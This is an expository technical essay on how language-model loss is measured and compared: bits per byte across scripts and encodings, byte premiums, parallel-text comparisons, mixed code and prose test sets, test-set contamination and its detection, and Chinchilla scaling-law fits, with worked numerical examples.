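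The markers are easy to predict, and in some scripts much of the rest is too. Every character in Unicode's Tamil block starts with the same byte. A model that gives all 128 positions in the block the same probability needs 7 bits per three-byte character of Tamil text, or 2.3 bits per byte. An equally crude model of English, which spreads its probability evenly over the 128 one-byte characters, needs 7 bits per byte.

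Here is the chocolate sentence again with three translations. The English total is the 14 bits from before, and the other totals are made up:

| Language | Sentence | Characters | Bytes | Total bits | Bits per byte | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | I really like chocolate | 23 | 23 | 14 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 我很喜欢巧克力 | 7 | 21 | 15 | 0.71 | 2.14 |
| Russian | Я очень люблю шоколад | 21 | 39 | 16 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
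| Hindi | मुझे चॉकलेट बहुत पसंद है | 24 | 64 | 18 | 0.28 | 0.75 |

Hindi has the lowest bits per byte but the highest total bits. Chinese has the highest bits per byte and per character because it fits the sentence into seven characters, but its total is the second lowest, after English.

The scores also depend on the choice of UTF-8. UTF-16, another standard encoding, uses two bytes for every character in these four sentences. With UTF-16 byte counts, the English score would halve to 0.30 and the Hindi score would rise to 0.38, so English would look better than Hindi even though the probabilities are the same.

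Measured bits per byte are very low for scripts that use three bytes per character. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) reports 0.32 to 0.43 for Telugu, Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam, whereas the 8-billion-parameter models in *SuperBPE* scored about 0.75. Bits per byte still works for comparing models on the same language. On Tamil, the Dravidian paper's Tamil-only model has lower bits per byte than its multilingual model (0.359 against 0.385), despite a higher perplexity per token (50.8 against 44.0).

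### The byte premium

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured how many bytes languages need for the same content. A language's byte premium is the number of bytes in a text divided by the number in its English counterpart. They computed it for 1,155 languages from collections of translations. The last column below shows the score a language would get if its total code length matched that of an English text at 0.75 bits per byte:

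| Language | Byte premium | Bits per byte at equal total |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Korean | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| Arabic | 1.47 | 0.51 |
| Russian | 1.82 | 0.41 |
| Hindi | 2.37 | 0.32 |
| Tamil | 2.73 | 0.27 |
| Burmese | 5.10 | 0.15 |

The premium is bytes per character multiplied by the number of characters needed for the same content, both relative to English. For the Russian chocolate sentence, these ratios are 1.86 and 0.91, which gives a premium of 1.70. For the Chinese one, they are 3 and 0.30, which gives 0.91. Arnett and colleagues found that a language's bytes per character hardly varies between collections, so most of the uncertainty is in the second ratio. A few premiums look wrong, such as 1.97 for Irish, since Scottish Gaelic is closely related, uses the same alphabet and gets 0.99. The Irish figure probably reflects badly matched translations.

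Multiplying a bits-per-byte score by the premium gives a rough score per byte of English translation. The Tamil-only model's 0.359 becomes about 0.98, which no longer looks better than typical English scores. The premium also matters when comparing the sizes of training sets in different languages. By this measure, 1 GB of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 MB of English.

Some languages take more bytes than English to encode the same content, and much of the difference is redundancy that a compressor can remove. For a language that takes four times as many bytes, gzip reduces the ratio to about 1.7. Dividing loss by bytes therefore gives a model credit for removing redundancy that the encoding added.

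The encoding can also affect how well a model learns. Jang and colleagues trained small models on the same text in different encodings and compared their loss per character, counting every distinct character equally. In Tamil, the loss was about the same across encodings, although the longest used roughly eight times as many symbols as the shortest. In Chinese and Korean, more compact encodings generally gave lower loss. Rescaling by the byte premium corrects the divisor, but it can't correct for an encoding that makes the text harder to learn.

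### Comparing languages on translated text

Another option is to compare total code lengths on parallel text, which is the same content in several languages. Cotterell and colleagues trained a model for each of 21 languages on speeches from the European Parliament. They divided every code length by the number of characters in the *English* version, so the divisor couldn't affect the ranking. They illustrate the problem with using each language's own character count with the Czech word *puč* and its German equivalent, *Putsch*. If each word takes 12 bits, the Czech one gets 4 bits per character and the German one 2, because the German spelling uses four letters for the last sound.

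The choice of divisor changed their results. Their neural models scored 0.78 bits per character in French and 0.85 in English, which makes French look easier. In bits per English character, French scored 0.92, while English stayed at 0.85, tied with Danish for the lowest score of all.

This method assumes that a speech and its translation carry about the same information. Cotterell and colleagues found higher loss in languages with many word endings, such as Finnish, and the pattern disappeared when they stripped the endings. The experiment can't show whether the loss was higher because the endings carry extra information or because the models failed to predict them.

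Mielke and colleagues extended the comparison to 69 languages by adding 106 Bibles. Their statistical model separates the content of a passage from the difficulty of a language, with some noise on top:

code length ≈ information in the passage × e^(difficulty of the language)

A difficulty of 0.05 means about 5% more bits than a difficulty of zero. When the researchers retested the 21 parliamentary languages with better models, the link between difficulty and word endings was no longer significant. They attribute differences between translations to the quality of the models "unless the translators added or removed information". Grammar can force translators to do this. For example, English nearly always requires a writer to mark whether a noun is singular or plural, and other languages have different requirements.

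Difficulty also varies between translations of the Bible into the same language. Among 11 German Bibles, it had a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.076 across all 106 Bibles. Four English translations of another collection varied by only about 0.01. A gap of a few percent between two languages could therefore come from the choice of translation. Mielke and colleagues also found that translated language seemed about 3% easier to predict than original writing, but their models had trained mostly on translations. The difference practically vanished when the researchers balanced the training text.

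More recent papers question whether translations are comparable at all. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) gives the example of a Spanish question that could be translated into English as "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". If the Spanish has a perplexity of 20 and the English versions have 22 and 18, which language looks easier depends on the translator's choice.

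In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) compared losses on about 2,000 English sentences and four German versions of each, including two deliberate paraphrases. For 47% of the sentences, the English loss fell between the lowest and highest German losses, so which language had the lower loss depended on the German version chosen. They conclude that equal meaning doesn't guarantee equal information, because loss measures the probability of a particular wording.

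Their evidence is weaker for whole test sets than for single sentences. German had the lower average loss in all four original versions. The ranking became inconsistent only when they sorted the versions of each sentence from easiest to hardest, and no ordinary test set would be built that way. They also used loss per token, which depends on each language's tokenizer.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues for using total code length. It compares 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, all trained on translations of the same material. The ranking of languages in bits per byte closely followed the number of bytes in the test text, with a correlation of −0.94, and Chinese ranked last. Total code length had no significant correlation with the number of bytes, characters or tokens, though ten languages are too few to rule one out. The English total was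 lower than the German total even when the researchers used the easier of two independent German translations for each sentence. They excluded paraphrases and acknowledge that including them could change this result.

The paper's clearest example is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English:

| Test language | Perplexity per token | Total loss per sentence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.8 | 99 |
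| Chinese | 32.8 | 278 |
| Arabic | 12.2 | 251 |
| Russian | 9.5 | 249 |

GPT-2 appears to be best at Russian by perplexity, because its tokenizer breaks Cyrillic into small, easily predicted pieces. But its total loss is 2.5 times as high in Russian as in English. Russian has a byte premium of 1.82, meaning it takes 1.82 times as many bytes as English to express the same content, so bits per byte would show a ratio of only about 1.4.

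This proposal assumes that all languages encode roughly the same amount of information in equivalent sentences. *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges that linguists disagree about this and argues that any remaining difference comes from the languages, not from an engineering choice. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends measures per character, per byte or per morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word), but warns that byte premiums distort such measures. Based on the evidence from GPT-2 and the 50 small models, total code length on at least a few hundred parallel sentences seems the better choice, provided that gaps of a few percent are not given much weight.

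### Code and prose

Programs also fill bytes with material that is easy to predict. Suppose a source file has these parts (the figures are made up):

| Part of the file | Bytes | Bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence notice | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Indentation and brackets | 600 | 60 | 0.10 |
| Names, strings and comments | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1.00 |
| Whole file | 3,000 | 1,480 | 0.49 |

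The part of the file that the programmer had to think about is harder per byte than a newspaper article that scores 0.80, even though the file as a whole looks much easier. The score also depends on layout. If 400 of the bytes are spaces and the programmer replaces every four with a tab, the program does the same thing, but the file shrinks from 3,000 bytes to 2,700 and its score rises to 0.55, assuming the model needs the same number of bits.

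Early measurements of the gap between code and English used n-gram models. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) cites results in which Java had 3 to 4 bits less entropy per token than English. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found Java more repetitive than English even after accounting for grammar and syntax in several ways. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites findings that the names of variables and functions cause most of the unpredictability in code, while syntax tokens make it look more predictable. A gap also appears with newer models and in bits per byte. For instance, Maliyawala and Lisal's token model scored 0.600 bits per byte on code and 0.916 overall.

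Parallel text can't solve this problem, because a program and an English description of it don't carry the same information. An improvement of 0.05 bits per byte would lower the score by 10% for the file above and by 6% for the article, and there is no agreed way to decide which improvement is larger. This is especially a problem when a laboratory tests its models on its own code.

### Averages over mixed text

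Many test sets combine these kinds of text. *Byte Language Models*, for example, uses a validation set of web pages, books, academic papers, Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and code. Even when both models predict the same documents, the proportions can decide which one wins. Suppose models E and F have these scores in bits per byte:

| Test text | Model E | Model F | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.80 | 0.77 | F |
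| Code | 0.45 | 0.52 | E |
| 80% prose, 20% code | 0.73 | 0.72 | F |
| Half prose, half code | 0.625 | 0.645 | E |

Switching from the first mixture to the second would also improve model E's score by 14% without any change to the model.

*Paloma*, from 2023, splits the average into 546 domains of English and code, such as individual Reddit forums and programming languages, with a target of about 100,000 tokens for each. The researchers trained six models with a billion parameters on different collections of text. Perplexities were around 1.2 for the easiest programming languages and around 12 for the easiest Reddit forums, or roughly 0.2 and 2.5 nats per token. (Their overall figure leaves code out, because they couldn't screen it for overlap with the training data.)

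The overall score also depends on how results are averaged across domains. *Paloma* reports both a pooled perplexity, which weights each domain by its number of tokens, and an average of the domains' separate perplexities, which a single extreme domain can dominate. One model trained only on filtered web pages had a perplexity of 391,171 on a set of arXiv papers, which contain a lot of LaTeX typesetting code, but only 14 on an overlapping set of academic papers from another source. If six domains of equal size had a perplexity of 14 and a seventh had 391,171, the average perplexity would be about 55,900 and the pooled perplexity about 60.

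Differences in perplexity between domains can come from document length as well as subject matter. *Paloma* found higher perplexities on short posts from the social network Gab than on long 4chan threads, mostly because a long thread gives the model more context.

Even within a single domain, a small part of the vocabulary accounts for much of the average loss. On text from 100 websites, about 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of one model's total loss. Common tokens are easier to predict on average, but they occur so often that their losses add up. A token that makes up 4% of a text and has an average loss of 1.5 nats contributes 0.06 nats to the loss per token. A rare name with a loss of 8 nats that occurs once in 100,000 tokens contributes 0.00008 nats, so 750 such names would contribute as much as the common token. A model could therefore become much better at predicting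 rare names with hardly any change in its overall loss.

The choice of text also affects how loss relates to task performance. *Paloma* reports a preliminary analysis in which lower loss correlated with better scores on certain tasks for some text sources and with worse scores for others.

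## Test text that was in the training data

A model can also have a low loss on a test set because the text was in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Training raises the probability of every passage in that data, and a passage that occurs often enough can reach a probability close to 1. Encoding that passage with the model then takes almost no bits, but the model predicts new text no better than before.

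When a model has memorized test passages, their code length is shorter, so every measure based on code length falls, and changing the unit doesn't fix this. The shorter code length is still correct, unlike the code lengths from tokenizers that discard capitals. A receiver with the same model could recover a memorized passage from its few bits of code, because the parameters already store most of the passage.

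### How much memorized text it takes

Suppose that a model has memorized a share f of the test text and encodes it at almost no cost. The rest still has the loss L that the whole text would have had without contamination:

measured loss = (1 − f) × L

If L is 0.76 bits per byte and the measured loss is 0.70, then f = 1 − 0.70/0.76, or about 8%. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 could therefore come from a much better model or from the same model having memorized about 8% of the test set.

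The memorized share of a test text has to be measured in bits, and it can differ a lot from the share measured in bytes. In the program file from the last section, the licence notice was a third of the bytes but only 20 of the 1,480 bits, so memorizing it lowers the file's score by 1.4%. Memorizing 500 bytes of names and comments, which take one bit per byte, would lower it by 34%.

Most memorization is also partial, and it depends on how many copies the training data contains. The more general calculation splits the test text into groups and adds up the savings:

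proportional fall in loss = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + …

Here s is a group's share of the bits without contamination, and r is the proportion of those bits that the model saves. With made-up figures:

| Copies in the training data | Share of the bits (s) | Saving (r) | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 40% | 1.2% |
| 100 or more | 1% | 95% | 0.95% |
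| Whole test set | 100% | | 2.55% |

Here 12% of the test set overlaps with the training data, but the loss falls only from 0.76 to 0.74. For the loss to fall to 0.70, 16% of the test set would have to overlap if the model saved half of the bits on every overlapping passage, or 79% if it saved 10% of them.

### Copies, quotations and paraphrases

Exact copies are common even in datasets whose builders tried to remove them, and a random split can put copies of the same text in both the training and validation parts. The builders of C4, a collection of web pages, had already removed repeated paragraphs, but *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times in the training part and 61 times in the validation part.

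Test text that repeats training text can lead to false findings as well as misleadingly low losses. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) re-examines small models of artificial languages, some of which seemed surprisingly easy to learn given how complex their rules were. In one language, nearly 96% of a million test samples were either "a" or "aa", both of which were in the training set. Across the languages, greater overlap between test and training data correlated with lower test loss (−0.75 and −0.65 for the two training set sizes).

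A near copy differs from the training text in a few places. Lee and colleagues show two flight advertisements that are identical except for the airports, countries and dates. A model that has memorized the template saves bits on most of the page but still has to predict those details. When a new document quotes a passage from the training data, the model saves bits only on that passage.

Training data can also contain the same content as a test in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this a semantic duplicate in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. One example is a function that solves a test problem, flattening a nested list, but with different variable names and a different method. They searched about 260 GB of training data from Olmo 3, an open model, and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of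 basic Python, and for 76% of the problems from the competition site CodeForces.

Semantic duplicates can raise test scores considerably. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half of a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. The effect on loss is probably smaller, because the model still has to predict the test's exact wording. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found no such benefit from exact copies. Their models memorized mathematics problems but solved almost none of them once they were reworded. But those models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve hardly any problems without memorization, so they had little existing ability for the copies to improve.

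Test text that only shares a subject with the training data is not contaminated in the usual sense. A model that learns biology from one textbook and then predicts another one well has generalized, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

### Overlaps in real training data

When OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in 2019, its researchers measured what share of the eight-word sequences in common test sets also occurred in the model's training data. The share ranged from 0.9% for the Penn Treebank to 6.3% for enwik8, with an average of 3.2%. The test sets' average overlap with their own official training sets was higher, at 5.9%, and the overlap for the One Billion Word benchmark was 13.2%.

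Many of the matches were common phrases, so these percentages overstate how much of the test text was memorized. On LAMBADA, leaving out every passage with any overlap raised GPT-2's perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7, an increase of only about half a percent in the loss.

Lee and colleagues looked for near copies of whole documents and compared the perplexity of published models on duplicated and unique test text. The last two columns convert their figures to loss:

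| Model and test set | Perplexity, duplicates | Perplexity, unique text | Perplexity, whole set | Loss on duplicates, relative to unique text | Loss on whole set, relative to unique text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, One Billion Word | 10.11 | 23.58 | 21.77 | −27% | −2.5% |
| GROVER-Base, news articles | 13.77 | 15.73 | 15.44 | −5% | −0.7% |
| GROVER-XL, news articles | 7.68 | 9.45 | 9.15 | −9% | −1.4% |

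About 14% of the news articles in the validation set had a near copy in the training set. If the models had memorized these articles perfectly, the measured loss would have been about 14% too low. It was about 1% too low, because the near copies reduced the models' loss on these articles by only a small fraction. The reduction was nearly twice as large for the larger GROVER model as for the smaller one.

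Repeated text may be easier to predict, so the gap may not be entirely due to memorization. To check this, Lee and colleagues trained models with and without the duplicates. The models trained without duplicates had much higher perplexity on the duplicated validation text than the models trained with them, but similar perplexity on the unique text, so memorization explains at least part of the gap.

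The table also indicates that contamination explains very little of Transformer-XL's lead over GPT-2 on the One Billion Word benchmark. Transformer-XL, the best earlier model on that benchmark, had trained on the benchmark's own training set. Without the duplicates, its perplexity would be about 23.6, still far below GPT-2's 42.2.

### Inserting test text on purpose

Experiments that add test text to the training data at random provide the cleanest evidence. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with either 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was also trained on book passages, biographies and benchmark questions, each inserted between 0 and 256 times. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training data.

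The 8-billion-parameter models memorized text after fewer copies than the smaller models did, and a given number of copies had less effect in the larger training set. When the researchers inserted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized it. Text inserted in the last quarter had a stronger effect than text spread over the whole run.

Loss was also a more sensitive measure than recitation. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on less data had a clearly lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies, but an effect on word-for-word reproduction appeared only from 16 copies. A laboratory therefore can't show that test text in the training data didn't affect its loss by showing that the model doesn't recite the test set.

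Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured how quickly the effect of training on test questions fades in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They inserted benchmark questions up to 144 times into the training data of a model with 124 million parameters, then continued training on new text. After about 100 new tokens per parameter, five times the usual rule of thumb for a whole training run, the model was no more accurate on the inserted questions than on others. With OLMo-7B, inserting questions four times raised accuracy by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found significant forgetting.

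This suggests that a few stray copies early in a long training run do little harm. But the fading depends on new text. When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the gap in loss stopped shrinking before it reached zero. They also estimate, from the settings of the training run alone, that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data, but the estimate does not cover the other nine tenths.

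Schaeffer and colleagues report the largest effect on loss. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They fitted a curve to the losses of the models trained without the test set and extrapolated to unlimited compute, which gave a limit of 3.594. Almost all of the models trained with a single copy had a loss below that limit. With 316 copies, the fitted limit was 0.035.

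The single-copy result should be read with caution. The limit of 3.594 is extrapolated from five small models, and a much larger clean model might well go below it. One copy of the test set, about 1.4 million tokens, was also a large share of the largest model's training data, at 0.02%. In the 15 trillion tokens of a model like Llama 3, one copy would be about 2,000 times more diluted, though a larger model also memorizes more from each copy. Nobody has published an experiment at the scale of the leading models that shows which effect is stronger.

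### Filtering the training data

As a precaution, developers usually search the training data for test text and remove the matches. GPT-3's developers looked for shared sequences of 13 words, and many others have adopted that rule.

The amount of test text found in the training data depends heavily on the definition of a match. In the news collection, Lee and colleagues found near copies of 14.4% of the validation articles in the training set, but only 3.4% of the validation tokens were in a 50-token sequence that also occurred there. For the One Billion Word benchmark, the figures were 4.9% and 0.02%, the second being so low because most of the benchmark's sentences are shorter than 50 tokens. *HRM-Text* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model for contamination on DROP, a reading test, and found a statistically significant effect with 13-token matches but not with 20-token matches.

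Matching shorter spans of text catches more copies but also flags stock phrases. This is a particular problem for code, which *Paloma* leaves unfiltered because programs consist largely of short lines that many other programs share.

Filters mostly miss semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tested filtering methods published by several laboratories on the semantic duplicates they had found. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 11%. For MBPP, all the methods together removed only 0.6%. Training data can also contain exact copies of test items. One of Olmo 3's post-training datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a puzzle benchmark on which Olmo 3's developers reported results, though they have since fixed this.

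Filtering is also a problem when comparing models from different laboratories, because a laboratory must have the test set before training to filter it out. If one laboratory removes its own test text from its training data and a competitor doesn't know what that text is, only the competitor's model can benefit from copies in its training data.

### Fresh text and private text

Testers can avoid most copying by using text written after every model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, though new pages still quote and repost old ones. Fresh text also differs from older text in its topics, names and style. Wei and colleagues discuss a benchmark for testing methods of detecting training data, which sorted Wikipedia articles into those written before and after a model's cutoff. Other researchers found that dates and similar cues were enough to tell the two groups apart, so success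 on the benchmark didn't show that a method had detected memorization.

A higher loss on fresh text is weak evidence of contamination in the older text, but comparison with a second model can help. Suppose a model scores 0.70 bits per byte on code from 2024 and 0.76 on code from late 2026, a difference of 8.6%. An older model, trained on neither, scores 0.80 and 0.84, a difference of 5%. The remaining difference of about 3% could come from contamination, legitimate knowledge of the libraries and habits of 2024, or both. Text stays fresh only until the next model's training cutoff, so a curve that covers several years of models needs either a new test set each time or one that nobody has published.

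A private test set, such as the held-out code behind OpenAI's loss curve, can stay the same for years, but it may still contain code that is also in the training data. Programmers copy functions from public projects, adapt examples from documentation and include whole libraries. As with the program file, shared licence notices hardly affect the loss, while a shared function can affect it a great deal. To measure the effect, a laboratory would have to search its training data for passages from the private set and report the loss with and without the matches.

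Outsiders also can't check for overlap when the training data is private. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) notes that OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on CodeForces problems and claimed there was no contamination, a claim others later disputed. The paper recommends that developers publish overlap figures, since only they can search the training data. It also warns that testing can leak a test set if a company stores the questions that testers send to its model and later trains on them.

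### Testing for membership

Researchers without access to the training data can try to infer from a model's probabilities whether a passage was in it. In these membership tests, unusually low loss suggests that it was. Some tests compare the loss with the passage's size after ordinary compression, because repetitive text can have low loss even if it wasn't in the training data. Others use only the least probable tokens, since a memorized passage should contain few tokens with very low probability.

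The usual score for such a test is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On the largest *Hubble* model, with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, Wei and colleagues measured:

| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52–0.58 |
| 4 | 0.55–0.73 |
| 16 | 0.72–0.94 |
| 64 | 0.99–1.00 |

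The ranges cover four tests on three kinds of text. The tests are almost useless for detecting single copies, but single copies can still lower the average loss. Suppose the losses of passages are normally distributed around 2.7 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.4. An AUC of 0.54 then corresponds to a reduction of about 0.06 nats, or 2% of the loss. This is too small, compared with the differences between passages, for any test to reliably pick out the copied ones. But if every passage in the test set appeared once in the training data, the average loss would still be 2% too low, which is more than the gap between many of the models compared in earlier sections.

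A developer can measure this effect directly by contaminating some of the test set on purpose, as Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. The developer inserts randomly chosen test items into the training data a known number of times, keeps others out, and uses the difference between the two groups to calibrate a membership test. This test then estimates how likely each remaining item is to be contaminated. Ten examples are enough for the simplest version, and calibration on Wikipedia passages often carries over to other datasets.

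The method corrects benchmark accuracy, but the same comparison would also give the savings r needed for the loss calculation. Like membership tests, it is weak at detecting text that appears only once in the training data. Even after the suspicious items are discarded, the corrected score can still be too good. If harder passages are more likely to be contaminated, the remaining ones are easier than the original test set.

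### When only the words overlap

Removing every copied passage still leaves a more general kind of overlap, because training data and test text can use similar words. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured it with a unigram cross-entropy:

overlap score = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the share of a benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share for the training data. The score is low when the benchmark's common words are also common in the training data. If *enzyme* makes up one in 1,000 words of a science test, it adds 0.017 bits to the score when it is one in 100,000 words of the training data and 0.020 bits when it is one in a million. Word order does not affect the score.

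Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters on four collections of web text. On all ten benchmarks, models trained on collections with lower overlap scores were more accurate. This comparison is weak evidence because the collections differ in many ways besides vocabulary. So they also selected documents from one collection to match the words of seven benchmarks, and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens of each selection. Accuracy on those seven benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in the overlap score. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend.

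Copied test questions could produce the same pattern, so the researchers looked for them. In nine of 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions shared a 13-word sequence with samples of up to a million documents from each training collection. Removing the matching documents and training again reduced the gain from 4.1 to 3.4 points. The samples may have missed copies elsewhere in the collections, and 13-word matches miss paraphrases. Still, most of the gain remained, so it probably comes mainly from something other than verbatim copying.

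Spiesberger and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they trained a model on the texts most similar to benchmark questions, leaving out duplicates, its accuracy barely changed. But they gave a finished model a small amount of extra training, while Kim and colleagues changed all the text a model learned from. Word overlap is also clearly a limited explanation, since it failed to predict scores on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

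A model that has learned how often *enzyme* occurs in scientific writing will predict new scientific writing better even if no test passage leaked into its training data, so it would be a stretch to call this contamination. The overlap score is exactly the loss per word of a model that knows only the word frequencies of its training data, so training data that resembles the test set lowers a model's loss before it has learned anything about word order. But the advantage is specific to one kind of text. A model trained on more code will tend to have a lower loss on code and may have a higher loss on novels. If a laboratory chose training documents to match the vocabulary of the test set, the model's test loss would exaggerate how well it predicts text in general, even if no test text was copied.

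## Scaling laws and forecasts built on loss

Laboratories also use loss to predict how well models they haven't trained yet will perform. They train a series of small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to the losses, and extend it to larger compute budgets. They can also use the curve in reverse, to estimate how much compute would normally produce a given loss, but a small error in the loss then causes a large error in the estimate.

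### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law comes from the 2022 DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues that introduced Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and described the losses with one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The A term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the B term is the extra loss from limited data. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the irreducible loss.

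Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have DeepMind's losses, so they recovered them from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts, to an accuracy of about 0.01. The last two rows below apply each set of constants to Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
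| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Part of that loss above E | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The refit describes the recovered data better. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. DeepMind's paper also rounded b, the exponent in the data term, to 0.28, which makes that term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

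The 2022 constants imply that a model should get about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on only 20. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with the 2022 paper's two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the 2022 paper's advice on balancing parameters and data holds up when the analysis changes. That advice is therefore better supported than the value of E.

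### What a new tokenizer does to the constants

Suppose that a laboratory switches to a tokenizer whose tokens are s times as long. To isolate the change of units, suppose also that a model of a given size, trained on a given text, predicts as well as before. Its loss per token is then s times as high, and the same training text contains 1/s times as many tokens. Substituting both into the formula gives:

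- E becomes s × E
- A becomes s × A
- B becomes s^(1−b) × B
- a and b stay the same

With tokens that are 10% longer, the 2022 constants become E = 1.86, A = 447 and B = 440, though they still describe the same models.

No such conversion rule exists for a change of test text, which can alter any of the law's five constants. Text full of boilerplate has a low loss floor, and extra parameters or data may help more on one kind of text than on another. The laboratory has to score its small models on the new text and fit the law again.

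In practice, the exponents also differ between studies. For a given amount of compute C there is a best split between parameters and data, and with that split the law reduces to:

L − E = c / C^k, where k = ab/(a + b)

The compute exponent k is 0.155 for the 2022 fit and 0.178 for the refit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 on their own models, close to the 0.092 to 0.106 found by an earlier study that used the same tokenizer and slightly different data. They point out that DeepMind used a different tokenizer and different data. A change of units can't alter an exponent, so the gap must have another cause, such as the training data, the range of model sizes, the assumed loss floor, or an effect of the tokenizer on learning.

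### Why 1.69 is not a property of language

The value of E, 1.69, is in nats per token, so it depends on the tokenizer. People sometimes read it as the entropy of text, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. If that were right, the byte-level model by Choe and colleagues, which had a loss of 0.61 nats per token, would predict better than a perfect predictor, which is impossible.

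Measuring E in bits per byte removes the tokenizer from the unit, but the result still depends on how the text is stored. Limisiewicz and colleagues made an inflated copy of their English data by adding a dummy byte between the original bytes. This lowered the best loss at 10²⁰ FLOP from 0.960 to 0.492 bits per byte, although the dummy bytes added no information.

E is also an extrapolation, because none of the models reached it. Two fits to largely the same training runs put it at 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token. Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted a law in bits per byte and estimated E at 0.70 for models that group bytes internally and 0.68 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.74) for models with ordinary tokenizers. Comparing these figures with DeepMind's requires knowing the average length of DeepMind's tokens. If they average 4 bytes, 1.69 nats per token is 0.61 bits per byte, but if they average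 4.5, it is 0.54.

Their law also shows that a fitted floor can be unreliable far outside the range of the data. The law includes a penalty for tokens of the wrong length, and the best length slowly falls as compute grows. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it predicts 0.90 bits per byte for the ordinary tokenizer, worse than the 0.85 they measured at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A model shouldn't get worse with 50,000 times as much compute, so the law must fail somewhere in between.

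### How a 1% error in loss grows

To turn a loss into compute, solve the short form of the law for C. Only the gap between the loss and E matters:

C₁ / C₂ = [(L₂ − E) / (L₁ − E)]^(1/k)

With the 2022 constants, a model with a loss of 1.90 is 0.21 above the irreducible loss. If the measured loss is 1% too high, at 1.919, this gap becomes 0.229, about 9% larger. The gap is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.155, so the model appears to have used about 1.75 times less compute than it did (1.09^(1/0.155) ≈ 1.75).

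The same calculation for other errors, again for a true loss of 1.90, gives:

| Loss reads too high by | Compute looks too low by a factor of (2022 fit) | (2024 refit) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1.75 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| 4% | 7.3 | 39 |
| 10% | 64 | 800 |

Errors in the other direction are worse. If the measured loss is 1% too low, the compute estimate is 1.8 times too high with the 2022 constants and 4.3 times too high with the refit. If it is 4.4% too low, it falls below the refit's floor, so no amount of compute could explain it.

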